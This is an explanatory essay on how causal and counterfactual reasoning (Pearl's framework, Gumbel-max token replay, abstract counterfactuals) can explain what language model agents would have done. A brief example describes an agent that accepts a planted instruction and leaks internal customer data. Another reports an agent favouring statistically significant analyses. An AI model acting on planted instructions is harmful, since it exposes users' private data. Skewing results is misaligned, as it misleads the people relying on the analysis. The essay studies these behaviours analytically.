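# Counterfactual and causal explanations of language model agents

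## What does it mean to ask what a language model agent would have done?

A language model agent is a language model whose output is carried out as actions by a program, usually over many steps. The model writes text, and the program finds a command in the text, runs it, and returns the result to the model as more text. Such agents now write software, search the web and analyse data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

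When an agent does something unexpected, people tend to explain it as they would a colleague's behavior. They might say that it deleted a folder because it thought the files were scratch work, and that it would have asked first if the folder had been called "payroll". The second claim is a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened on that occasion if something had been different, given what did happen. People often back such claims with a small causal model whose variables are things like caution, goals or perceived risk. To check these claims, we first need to know what they mean for a program that picks its words partly at random. The standard account of counterfactuals comes from the theory of causal inference, and largely from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

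### From text to action

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes the basic loop of a language model agent. At each step, the model receives the user's prompt, the latest observation from the environment and a summary of earlier steps. It writes reasoning and then a snippet of code that uses the available tools. A program runs the snippet and appends the output as the next observation. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no code.

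*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) expresses much the same idea in symbols. At step $t$ the model produces a string $y_t$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on the prompt and the tokens so far. A fixed parser $\xi$ then extracts the executable command, $a_t = \xi(y_t)$. The string and the action are therefore different objects, and many differently worded strings may yield the same command.

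A chess program chooses from a list of legal moves, but nobody can write out such a list for an agent that can type anything into a terminal. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts these open-ended settings with older simulators, which fix the possible states and actions in advance. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that free text has to be interpreted before it counts as an action. A fixed menu of choices removes that problem, but "choice 1" can still mean one thing in one scene and the opposite in the next.

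Even a clear command can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before it. In an example from *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise internal customer feedback for the product team. The agent collects internal notes, extracts customer identifiers and accepts a planted instruction to share the summary outside the company. It then sends the summary to the requested recipient. Sending a summary is usually routine office work, but the earlier steps make it a leak.

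### One step as a structural causal model

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model by four ingredients: background variables $U$ (the noise terms), whose values come from outside the model; variables $V$ inside the model; a fixed function for each variable in $V$, which computes it from its direct causes and noise; and a probability distribution over $U$. All the randomness is in $U$, so fixing the values of $U$ determines the value of every variable in $V$.

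For a single step of an agent, Pona and colleagues write two equations:

$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t^A), \qquad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t^S)$$

The state $S_t$ consists of the current prompt and the model's parameters, meaning its weights and sampling settings. The action $A_t$ depends on the state and on the noise $U_t^A$, which is the randomness in sampling tokens. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a separate noise term $U_t^S$, which covers unpredictable events in the environment, such as a web server timing out. Pona and colleagues include the weights in the state because a researcher may want to ask what the agent would have done with a modified model, as well as with a modified prompt.

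An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, or replaces the function that computes it, and leaves the rest as it was. Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to show how this differs from observing a value. Nobody sees the dice, only their sum $X$ and their difference $Y$. If an observer learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. Now suppose someone announces "2" whatever the dice show. This is an intervention on $X$ and doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is still 0 with probability 1/6.

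An intervention on an agent might edit a line of the prompt, swap the weights or force a particular command. The experimenter then reruns the agent many times from the start and counts how often it does each thing. These frequencies form a rerun prediction, or interventional distribution, which does not use information about what the agent did before the change. Gunsilius and colleagues, for example, let an agent choose a statistical analysis, then reset the agent and replay it on resampled data to see whether it chooses the same analysis again. On data about immigration and support for welfare, the model GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

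### The three steps of a counterfactual

A counterfactual question is about a particular event that already happened, but a rerun discards the information about what happened. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) keeps that information by computing the answer in three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Use the evidence $e$ about what happened to infer the noise. By Bayes' rule the probabilities $P(u)$ become $P(u \mid e) = P(e \mid u)\,P(u)/P(e)$.
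2. *Action.* Make the change, by intervening on the model.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute the outcome in the changed model, using the noise inferred in step 1.

A small medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how the steps work and where they can go wrong. A patient took a drug and died, and we want to know whether the patient would have lived without it. Let a hidden coin toss $U_2$ stand for everything about the patient that matters to survival. In one model, the drug has no effect, and a patient survives exactly when $U_2 = 1$. This patient died, so $U_2 = 0$ (abduction). If we take the drug away (action), the patient still dies (prediction).

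In a rival model, patients with $U_2 = 1$ survive only if they take the drug, and patients with $U_2 = 0$ survive only if they don't. The treated patient's death again shows that $U_2 = 0$, but in this model the patient would have lived without the drug. No clinical trial can tell the two models apart, because in both of them half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. The models differ only in how the noise enters the function, and the counterfactual depends entirely on that difference.

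### Association, intervention, counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, usually pictured as the rungs of a ladder. We can ask a question at each level about the agent that leaked the summary.

*Association* is about which things occur together. The logs of many runs might show that runs with a planted instruction end in an outside email more often than runs without one. This could happen even if the agent ignored every such instruction, for instance if planted text tends to turn up in projects that already involve outside partners.

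*Intervention* concerns what happens if someone changes something. An example is how often the agent sends the summary outside in a hundred runs with the planted sentence deleted and the task kept the same.

A *counterfactual* question is about a single past case. In this run, the agent sent the summary outside. Would it still have done so if the sentence had not been there?

Experiments can narrow down the answer to a counterfactual question without settling it. Suppose the agent leaks in 60 of 100 reruns with the planted sentence and in 5 of 100 without it. Then at most 5% of the possible noise values lead to a leak both ways, while 60% lead to one when the sentence is present. So the chance that this particular leak would have happened without the sentence is between 0 and 5/60, or about 8%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, but when the two leak rates are closer, it can be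 too wide to be useful.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that some gap of this kind is normal. If a structural causal model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its experimental results would determine all its counterfactuals is zero. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on the internals of language models. They find that researchers often describe evidence from a lower rung in the language of a higher one, and they consider counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

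Pearl argues that experiments cannot test counterfactuals because nobody can take the patients who received a drug and see how the same people would have fared without it. Engineers can restore an agent's weights and prompt as often as they like, but an ordinary rerun draws new noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why this matters with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with new noise, it may thank the user for asking. A counterfactual continuation would reuse the original noise and stay closer to the original answer, for example by adding that purple is the colour of lavender. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) stresses that generating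 such a continuation requires specifying exactly how the sampler turns probabilities into tokens, because the probabilities alone do not determine this.

Ravfogel and colleagues also complain that papers on language models use causal terms loosely, especially "counterfactual". They have a point. Gunsilius and colleagues speak of replaying agents on "counterfactual versions of the data", yet the frequencies they measure belong on the intervention rung. Those frequencies show that an agent favours significant results in general, but not whether it would have reported something else on a given occasion.

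### Whose causal model?

Research on language models and counterfactuals runs together three subjects that have little to do with one another.

A causal model *of* the agent is an outsider's description of what makes the agent act. The two equations for $A_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ together form such a model. A causal model can also describe something with no intelligence, such as a pair of dice.

A causal model *inside* the agent would be the agent's own representation of how the world works. Pearl uses the term in this sense when he writes about people. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl thinks this is because people evaluate such sentences by operating on a mental model of what depends on what.

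Other work tests how well language models solve "what if" puzzles. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) shows a model a series of number pairs, points to one pair, and asks what its second number would have been had the first been different. Chatzi and colleagues mention a rapidly growing number of such studies, most of which use multiple-choice questions.

Even if an agent failed every such puzzle, there would still be an answer to what it would have done under another prompt. An agent that solved them all could still be wrong about itself, so if a user asks "what would you have done?", the reply is another sampled string whose accuracy needs checking. To explain an agent's action, an observer needs a causal model of the agent. The agent's own internal model matters only when the explanation cites the agent's beliefs or goals, because the explanation then depends on whether the agent has any.

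### The bear and the lion

Pona and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a text adventure. In one scene, an agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses an action from a numbered menu. In another, it meets a lion in the jungle, and the same numbers stand for different actions. The probabilities here are invented for the sake of calculation.

| Option | Woods | Probability | Jungle | Probability |
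|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face the bear | 0.40 | hide | 0.10 |
| 2 | hide | 0.35 | face the lion | 0.70 |
| 3 | run | 0.25 | run | 0.20 |

In the woods the agent picks 2 and hides. What would this agent have done in the jungle?

The rerun prediction is that the agent faces the lion with probability 0.70. Pona and colleagues hold that an observer who has watched the agent hide from a bear should raise the probability that it would also have been careful with a lion. One could argue instead for keeping the rerun prediction, since the 35% draw in the woods was luck and has no bearing on any other scene. An observer who attends only to the label would expect another 2, which in the jungle means walking up to the lion.

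The probabilities in the table don't determine which of them is correct. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that when there are several options, the same probabilities can go with different counterfactuals, depending on how the noise selects an option. For example, the noise could be a single random number between 0 and 1, with each option covering a stretch of that line as long as its probability. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, option 2 covers 0.40 to 0.75 in the woods, so the agent's number must lie in that range. In the jungle, option 2 covers 0.10 to 0.80, which includes the whole of that range, so the agent would certainly have faced the lion.

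If the actions are now laid out in the order hide, run, face, hiding from the bear means the number is between 0 and 0.35. In the jungle, hiding covers 0 to 0.10, running covers 0.10 to 0.30, and facing the lion covers the rest of the line. Only 0.05 of the possible 0.35 falls under facing the lion, so the agent would have faced it with probability 1/7 and would otherwise have hidden or run.

Both layouts reproduce every number in the table, so no number of reruns in either scene could show which is right. They give the lowest and highest probabilities of facing the lion that fit the table, 1/7 and 1, and every probability in between fits too.

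## Can a model's sampling noise show what it would have said instead?

The two layouts of the number line gave different results for the lion because they turned the same random number into different actions. A real language model runs on one particular sampler, so recording the sampler's random numbers, changing the prompt and reusing those numbers might show what the model would have said instead. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both published methods of this kind in 2024. The methods compute *token-level counterfactuals*, which reuse the noise that picked each token.

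### Adding noise and taking the largest

At each step a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The probability of token $v$ is $e^{\ell_v}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\ell_w}$ over all tokens $w$. A *Gumbel-max* sampler draws a separate random number $g_v$ for each token, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the largest total:

$$T = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + g_v), \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

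Each $u_v$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The double logarithm gives $g_v$ a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model maxima.

With this choice of noise, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The chance that token $w$'s total stays below some number $x$ is $\exp(-e^{\ell_w - x})$. For token $v$ to win with a total of $x$, every other total has to stay below $x$. Multiplying the chances for the other tokens by the probability density of $v$'s total at $x$, then integrating over all $x$, gives $e^{\ell_v}/\sum_w e^{\ell_w}$, which is the model's probability for $v$.

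In the woods, the agent's three options had probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Their logarithms can serve as logits: −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39. If the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the totals are −0.82, −0.15 and −1.09, so the agent picks option 2 and hides from the bear. In the jungle, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, and the same noise gives totals of −2.20, 0.54 and −1.31. The agent picks option 2 again, which now means facing the lion.

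Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, one of the most popular software libraries for neural networks, uses Gumbel-max sampling.

### Recording the noise, or reconstructing it

Chatzi and colleagues record the noise while the model writes. Keeping one number per vocabulary token per step would take a lot of memory, so they save the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise when they need it. They then change a token in the output, keep everything before it, and let the model rewrite everything after it with the old noise. (Restarting from the same random seed wouldn't work, because the new run begins partway through the text and the noise would land on the wrong tokens.)

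Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose noise nobody recorded, so they have to carry out Pearl's abduction step. For each token in the text, they

1. draw a total for the token that won, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$;
2. draw a total for every other token from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off so that it stays below the winner's;
3. subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.

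Many noise values could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues edit the text, while Ravfogel and colleagues mostly edit the model and ask how a given sentence would have come out under other weights. Later, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses replayed noise to generate counterfactual student writing, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies it to an agent, with a separate model for the environment's response.

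Chatzi and colleagues tested how much replaying the noise helps, using two small open models' answers to 2,000 questions from a large collection of chatbot conversations. They replaced one random token in each answer, once in the first half and once in the second, and had the model rewrite the rest with either fresh noise or the original noise. For both models, the original noise produced text closer to the original answer, as measured by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other).

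Even when the sampling noise is replayed, the new text can differ a lot from the original. In one example, a Captain Lyra seeks a magical island, finds treasure there and ends up alone. Changing her name to Maeve and replaying the noise left the next sentence identical, but this captain wished for her lost love and got him back. A small shift in the probabilities changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen, and every later token depended on that choice. This one pair of stories therefore doesn't show that the model gives captains named Maeve happier endings. Testing whether the name matters in general would require rerunning the story many times under each name.

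Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older open model, with MEMIT, a technique for rewriting a particular fact in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. The original model then continued the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences, and they replayed the reconstructed noise through the edited model. If the weights are unchanged, a replay reproduces each sentence exactly. Almost none of these sentences concerned the Louvre, so a perfectly precise edit should also have left them unchanged. They typically changed by 10–15% in edit distance, and MEMIT was the most precise of the techniques tested.

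On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the replay gave Rome 54.6% of the time and Paris 45.4%. This may understate how well the edit worked because, as Pona and colleagues note, replaying the noise always favors the token the model originally picked, which was Paris in these sentences.

### Counterfactual stability

One reason to prefer Gumbel noise to a number line is that the number line can give odd results, as an example from Oberst and Sontag shows. Four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and outcome 2 occurs. A different action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the outcomes lie along the line in numerical order, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.50, and under the other action that range corresponds to outcome 3. So outcome 3 would have happened, even though its probability fell and outcome 2's stayed the same.

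They rule this out with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Let $p$ be the probabilities in the actual situation and $p'$ those in the counterfactual one, and suppose outcome $i$ occurred. Then a different outcome $j$ could have occurred instead only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

This condition means that the result can change only to an option whose probability grew by a larger factor than the original result's did. A Gumbel-max sampler meets it because replaying the same noise changes each option's total (its log-probability plus its noise) by exactly $\log(p'/p)$. The original result had the highest total, so only an option that gained more can overtake it.

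When the setting changes from the woods to the jungle, the probability of option 1 falls to a quarter of its value, that of option 3 falls to 0.8 of its value, and that of option 2 doubles. If option 2 won in the woods, no other option can overtake it in the jungle, whatever the noise was. Replay therefore predicts with certainty that an agent that hid from the bear would have faced the lion.

Chatzi and colleagues also repeated their edit-distance test with a number-line sampler, which doesn't guarantee stability. Replay still kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but less so than with Gumbel noise.

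### Separate noise for separate scenes

Stability is a preference about what counterfactuals should look like, and data about the agent's choices can't confirm it. A sampler could use one set of Gumbel noise for the woods and another, drawn independently, for the jungle. As with the two number lines, we couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary sampler by rerunning the agent. But with this sampler, seeing the agent hide from the bear tells us only about the woods noise, so the probability that it would have faced the lion is 0.70, the same as the rerun prediction.

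Ravfogel and colleagues argue for Gumbel noise using a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed appeal plus independent random noise, and people pick the option with the highest total. If a language model's sampler works like this and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. However, this argument only determines the shape of the noise within a single context. It doesn't establish that the noise is the same in different contexts, since the sampler with separate noise also satisfies Thurstone's model in both scenes.

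Sharing the noise also makes the answer depend on labels. Suppose the jungle menu listed facing the lion as option 1 and hiding as option 2, and each action kept its probability. Nothing about the scene has changed, but the counterfactual has:

| Sampler | Chance of facing the lion | Same, with jungle options 1 and 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise in both scenes | 1 | 0.63 |
| Separate Gumbel noise for each scene | 0.70 | 0.70 |
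| Number line in the order hide, run, face | 1/7 | 1/7 |

With the swapped menu, shared noise gives the agent a 29% chance of hiding, up from zero. The entire increase occurs only because hiding now happens to have the same menu number in both scenes.

One way to handle this kind of uncertainty is to report a range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on counterfactual probabilities for simpler decision problems.

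### Is a counterfactual just a rerun?

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the noise shouldn't be in the causal model. Beckers replaces the structural causal model with a *nondeterministic causal model*, in which each variable has probabilities that depend on its direct causes. In a counterfactual scenario, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them change, the variable's value follows the model's original probabilities for the new causes.

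In a language model, the direct causes of each token are all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt. Changing one word of the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token in the reply, so nothing carries over from the actual reply. Beckers proves that

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*) \quad \text{whenever } x^* \neq x$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have replied $y^*$ to prompt $x^*$, given that it actually replied $y$ to prompt $x$. The right side is the rerun prediction. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*, in which the way to find out what a model would have said to another prompt is to give it that prompt. If the change comes in the middle of a reply, as when "blue" becomes "purple", the same rule keeps the text before the change and resamples everything after it.

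For changes to the prompt, this means that all three levels of Pearl's ladder (observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual question) give the same probabilities, though Beckers stresses that the probabilities still have different meanings.

The case for leaving out the noise is that nobody intends it to matter. Computers imitate chance with deterministic programs, which may start from something like the clock time. If we took that literally, what a model would have said to another prompt could depend on whether it got the prompt on Tuesday or Wednesday. Beckers thinks we should treat each token as a genuinely random draw, as computer scientists usually do when they define what a probabilistic program means.

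Beckers adds that users of the Gumbel method follow neither reading, since they substitute a sampler that suits them and assume that the model stays the same. This objection is somewhat weaker if PyTorch's default sampler is already Gumbel-max.

Another, more basic objection is that discarding the recorded noise from a run seems arbitrary, because the prompt has no effect on the random number generator. Similarly, if a gambler bets on tails and the coin lands heads, most people would accept that the gambler would have won by betting on heads, because the bet has no effect on the coin. I find this objection hard to dismiss when the question is what a program would have printed, but the swapped menu suggests that the answer may reveal little about the agent.

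### Does closeness spoil explanations?

Beckers's other argument is that stability makes counterfactual explanations harder to find. Such an explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output a lot, but stability biases the answer toward the original output. In Beckers's example, a variable has 1,000 equally likely values under either of two inputs, and it takes the value 1 under one of them. Stability implies that it would certainly have taken the value 1 under the other input too, whereas the simple semantics gives that a 1 in 1,000 chance.

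The example also counts against the simple semantics, which implies that the change of input would almost certainly have led to a different result, even though it had no effect on the probabilities. Anyone who looks for small changes that would probably have altered the output will therefore find this one, although it doesn't explain the output.

The same problem arises with the agent that leaked customer data. Suppose it leaks in 50% of runs whether or not the planted sentence is there. The simple semantics implies that half of all leaks wouldn't have happened without the sentence, even though the sentence doesn't change the leak rate. If we treat leaking as a single two-way choice and assume stability, every leak would have happened anyway. If the rates are instead 60% with the sentence and 50% without it, stability implies that one leak in six wouldn't have happened without the sentence,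 while the simple semantics still implies half.

So investigators can safely use the simple semantics for explanation only if they also rerun the *original* prompt and compare the two rates. That comparison shows that the sentence makes no difference in the first case and raises the rate by ten percentage points in the second, and it requires no assumption about noise.

Beckers also shows how to get stability without modeling the noise. A *selection function* picks which outcomes count as candidates, and their rerun probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With stability as the criterion, only option 2 remains a candidate in the original jungle menu, so the agent certainly faces the lion. With the swapped menu, all three options remain and the answer is 0.70. Shared Gumbel noise gives 0.63, so it adds something beyond stability. Beckers sees no good reason for this addition and cites proofs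 that many different samplers satisfy stability and can disagree widely. Selection functions can also serve other purposes, such as keeping only outputs that are very different from the original.

### What replay is good for

The best argument for replay is that it lets people compare individual cases. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a new treatment policy on their records, with blood sugar and diabetes deliberately left out. The new policy was worse than the old one, but standard evaluation methods rated it as better. Replay overestimated the new policy just as much on average, but it also predicted what would have happened to each patient under that policy.

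About 10% of the patients died but, according to the replay, would have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these records in detail and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The counterfactual was false, but it was useful for choosing which records to read.

Chatzi and colleagues tested Llama 3 for bias by comparing individual cases. They had it invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the records with the same sampling noise. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, but after the change, most women's incomes stayed the same or rose, and most men's stayed the same or fell. Rerunning the model from the same starting points without reusing the noise could also reveal an average effect like this. The number of people whose income stayed the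 same is less informative, because it depends on the choice of sampler, and Gumbel noise makes no change more likely.

Shared noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models. If the models are identical, independent runs will still differ by chance, but runs with the same noise will match exactly. More generally, sharing noise lowers the variance of the difference between two models' scores by twice the scores' covariance. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on multiple-choice computer science questions and needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was no reduction for very different ones.

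The benefit of shared noise doesn't depend on whether the paired answers are true counterfactuals. The average scores are the same with or without it, so its benefit is purely statistical.

But shared noise can change the result when a judge compares answers in pairs and the researchers count wins. Suppose two models give the better of two possible answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. With independent noise, the stronger model wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. With shared stable noise, it wins 10% and never loses. In rankings by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself under independent noise, but came first alone under shared noise. They suggest that chance may distort the usual rankings. But shared noise requires its own assumption about which answers belong together, and that assumption can't be checked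 against the data.

I would start with reruns to explain what an agent does. They work on closed commercial models, they don't depend on how the agent's options are numbered, and other people can repeat them. Replay is worth the extra work for finding individual cases to inspect, or for comparing similar models with less compute. With either method, an agent's caution in the woods doesn't make it more likely to be cautious in the jungle, which is why Pona and colleagues base their counterfactuals on the meaning of the action.

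## What changes when the counterfactual is about the meaning of an action?

Replaying a sampler's noise in a new scene can make an agent choose the same menu number even when that number means something else. An agent that hid from a bear in the woods can then end up confronting a lion in the jungle. Pona and colleagues' method, *abstract counterfactuals*, carries over the meaning of the action instead. It adds an *abstraction variable* to the agent's causal model to record what an action means in its context, such as whether it was cautious or reckless. If the agent was cautious in the woods, the method is supposed to make a cautious act more likely in the jungle, whatever its menu number.

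The new variable also changes the question from what the program would have printed, as in token replay, to what kind of action the agent would have taken. Pona and colleagues think this can be the better question when agents serve as models of something else, as in social simulations.

### A variable for meaning

Pona and colleagues add a third equation to the two for the action and the next state:

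$$Y_t = f_Y(A_t, S_t, U_t^Y)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the abstraction variable and $U_t^Y$ is its own noise term. The equation must include the state because "2" means hiding in one scene and facing the lion in the other.

The possible values of $Y$ also have to be chosen. In the *supervised* version, a person chooses the categories, and human annotations or a trained classifier assign actions to them. In the *unsupervised* version, a second language model both creates the categories and assigns actions to them. Pona and colleagues sample texts from the original situation and the changed one, pool them, and prompt GPT-4o mini to divide the pool into topics. They then give it one text at a time, ask for the number of the best topic, and use the probabilities it assigns to the topic numbers as the probabilities of $Y$ for that text.

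The unsupervised version doesn't need an expert, but its topics depend on which two situations are pooled. An investigator who compares the bear first with a lion and then with a burglar may get two different lists of topics, and may classify the same act in the woods in two different ways.

Supervised categories can be arbitrary too. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives "being grateful" and "acting like an idiot" as examples of concepts that can play a causal role even though nobody has decided how they relate to a detailed description of the world. "Cautious" is probably another. A classifier sets a boundary for such a concept, and a different classifier might set it elsewhere.

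### From one act to another

Suppose the agent was in state $s$ and its action had the meaning $y$. To find out what it would have done in state $s'$, the method takes three steps.

1. *Infer the noise behind the meaning.* Bayes' rule gives
$$P(u_Y \mid s, y) = P(u_Y)\,\frac{P(y \mid s, u_Y)}{P(y \mid s)}$$
The top of the fraction is the chance that a freshly sampled action has the meaning $y$ when the noise is $u_Y$.
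2. *Predict the new meaning.* Use the inferred noise in the new state, again with freshly sampled actions:
$$P^*(y') = \sum_{u_Y} P(y' \mid s', u_Y)\,P(u_Y \mid s, y)$$
3. *Turn the meaning back into an action.* For each possible meaning, find the probability of each action that could have it, then average over the meanings:
$$P^*(a') = \sum_{y'} \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}\,P^*(y')$$

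None of these steps uses the token noise, so the method needs only samples from the model and works on closed commercial models. If the action is a single token, as with a numbered menu, the model's exact token probabilities can replace the samples.

### The missing noise

In the woods, the agent hid with probability 0.35 and ran with probability 0.25. If both actions count as cautious, the probability of caution was 0.60. In the jungle, that probability is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

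If we apply the three steps as written, the observation has no effect. The scene and the chosen option determine whether an act is cautious, so $u_Y$ makes no difference, and we learn nothing about $u_Y$ from seeing a cautious act. Step 2 then gives the usual 0.30 for caution in the jungle, and step 3 gives 0.70 for facing the lion, which is the rerun prediction.

Pona and colleagues clearly intend something else, because they say the probability of caution should rise in this example. But they don't specify a distribution for the noise on $Y$.

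Uncertain labels don't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier mislabels one act in ten, and Gumbel noise determines which label it gives. The probability of a cautious act in the jungle rises from 0.30 to 0.36, but only because some of that noise carries over from one scene to the other. If the classifier chose between the labels with equal probability regardless of the act, the probability would return to 0.30. So the size of the shift depends on how the classifier makes mistakes and isn't evidence about the agent.

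To get the intended result, the noise has to help decide what kind of act the agent performs. One way to do this is to apply Gumbel-max sampling to the overall probability of each meaning:

$$Y = \arg\max_y\,(\log P(y \mid s) + g_y)$$

The model then samples an action from those with the chosen meaning, in proportion to their usual probabilities. Rerunning this revised model gives every action the same frequency as before. Pona and colleagues may have had something like this in mind, since they write of inferring noise for the "combined mechanism" that produces the action and its label.

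### The bear and the lion again

With Gumbel-max noise and two meanings, there is a simple formula for the probability that the meaning stays the same:

$$P^*(y) = \min\left(1, \frac{P(y \mid s')}{P(y \mid s)}\right)$$

Caution has probability 0.60 in the woods and 0.30 in the jungle, so an agent that was cautious in the woods has a 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 chance of being cautious in the jungle. In the jungle, hiding accounts for a third of the probability of caution and running for two thirds. The agent therefore hides with probability 0.17, runs with probability 0.33 and faces the lion with probability 0.50.

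These numbers stay the same if the menu lists the options in another order, which fixes the worst problem with token replay. But they depend on the choice of $Y$. Instead of caution, an investigator might record whether the agent stayed put or moved, or count hiding, running and facing the animal as three separate meanings.

| Method | Hide | Run | Face the lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
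| Token replay with the original menu | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstract, cautious or reckless | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Abstract, stays put or moves | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Abstract, three separate meanings | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

(Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

In this example, the choice of categories changes the total probability of caution, from 0.50 in the two-way version to 0.37 in the three-way version, which keeps more detail about what the agent did. Pona and colleagues say that the categories should be neither too coarse nor too fine, and leave the balance to expert judgment or to the method that discovers the topics.

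The figure of 0.50 also depends on what we assume about the noise. If 60% of noise values lead to caution in the woods and 30% do in the jungle, the two groups might not overlap at all, or the smaller one might lie entirely inside the larger one. If an agent hid from the bear in the woods, the chance that it would also hide from the lion in the jungle could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.50, so it is at least as likely to face the lion as to hide. Gumbel-max noise gives the highest value in that range.

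That answer may be precise enough for someone deciding whether to send the agent into the jungle. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* develops this idea for simpler decision problems. Its method finds changes to a policy that guarantee a chosen expected return under every causal model that fits, while changing few actions.

When an action can have more than two possible meanings, even assuming counterfactual stability is no longer enough to determine the counterfactual meaning. Some of the experiments with abstract counterfactuals use 28 categories.

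### If nothing had been different

An easy test for any account of counterfactuals is to ask what the agent would have done in exactly the same situation. If the agent hid from the bear, the answer should be that it would have hidden. Beckers calls this property consistency, and it holds for every account that Beckers compares.

Abstract counterfactuals don't have this property. With the revised noise, the agent would certainly have been cautious in the same woods, but it would have hidden with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58, and otherwise run. The equations as written do worse, because they let the agent face the bear with probability 0.40. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that the method predicts outcomes for a group of actions rather than a single one. That may be enough for a user who cares only about caution, but not for one who needs to explain why hiding was a mistake, because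 the method discards the information about which cautious action the agent took.

Pona and colleagues prove a different kind of consistency, which connects their counterfactuals to reruns. If we average the counterfactual probabilities of an action over all the noise values, weighted by how likely each was before anyone saw the agent act, we should get the rerun probability:

$$\sum_{y'} \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')} \sum_{u_Y} P(y' \mid s', u_Y)\,P(u_Y) = P(a' \mid s')$$

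In the proof, the inner sum is the ordinary probability of the meaning $y'$ in the new state, so it cancels the denominator. The remaining terms are the probabilities of doing $a'$ with each meaning, and they add up to the probability of doing $a'$.

The bear and lion example illustrates this numerically. In 60% of runs the agent is cautious in the woods and would face the lion with probability 0.50. In the other 40% it is reckless and would certainly face the lion. The overall probability of facing the lion is therefore 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.70, as in the reruns.

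This test is useful because a method that failed it would contradict the experiments. But passing doesn't help us choose between abstractions, because all three abstract rows in the table pass, and so would a variable that recorded whether the agent's command had an even number of letters.

### Testing it on games, biographies and Reddit comments

Pona and colleagues compared their method with token replay on three tasks. Only the first, MACHIAVELLI, involves an agent in an environment. It is a collection of text adventure games annotated for behaviours such as deception, stealing and killing. A small open model, OLMo-1B, chose from numbered options, and the annotations served as the abstraction.

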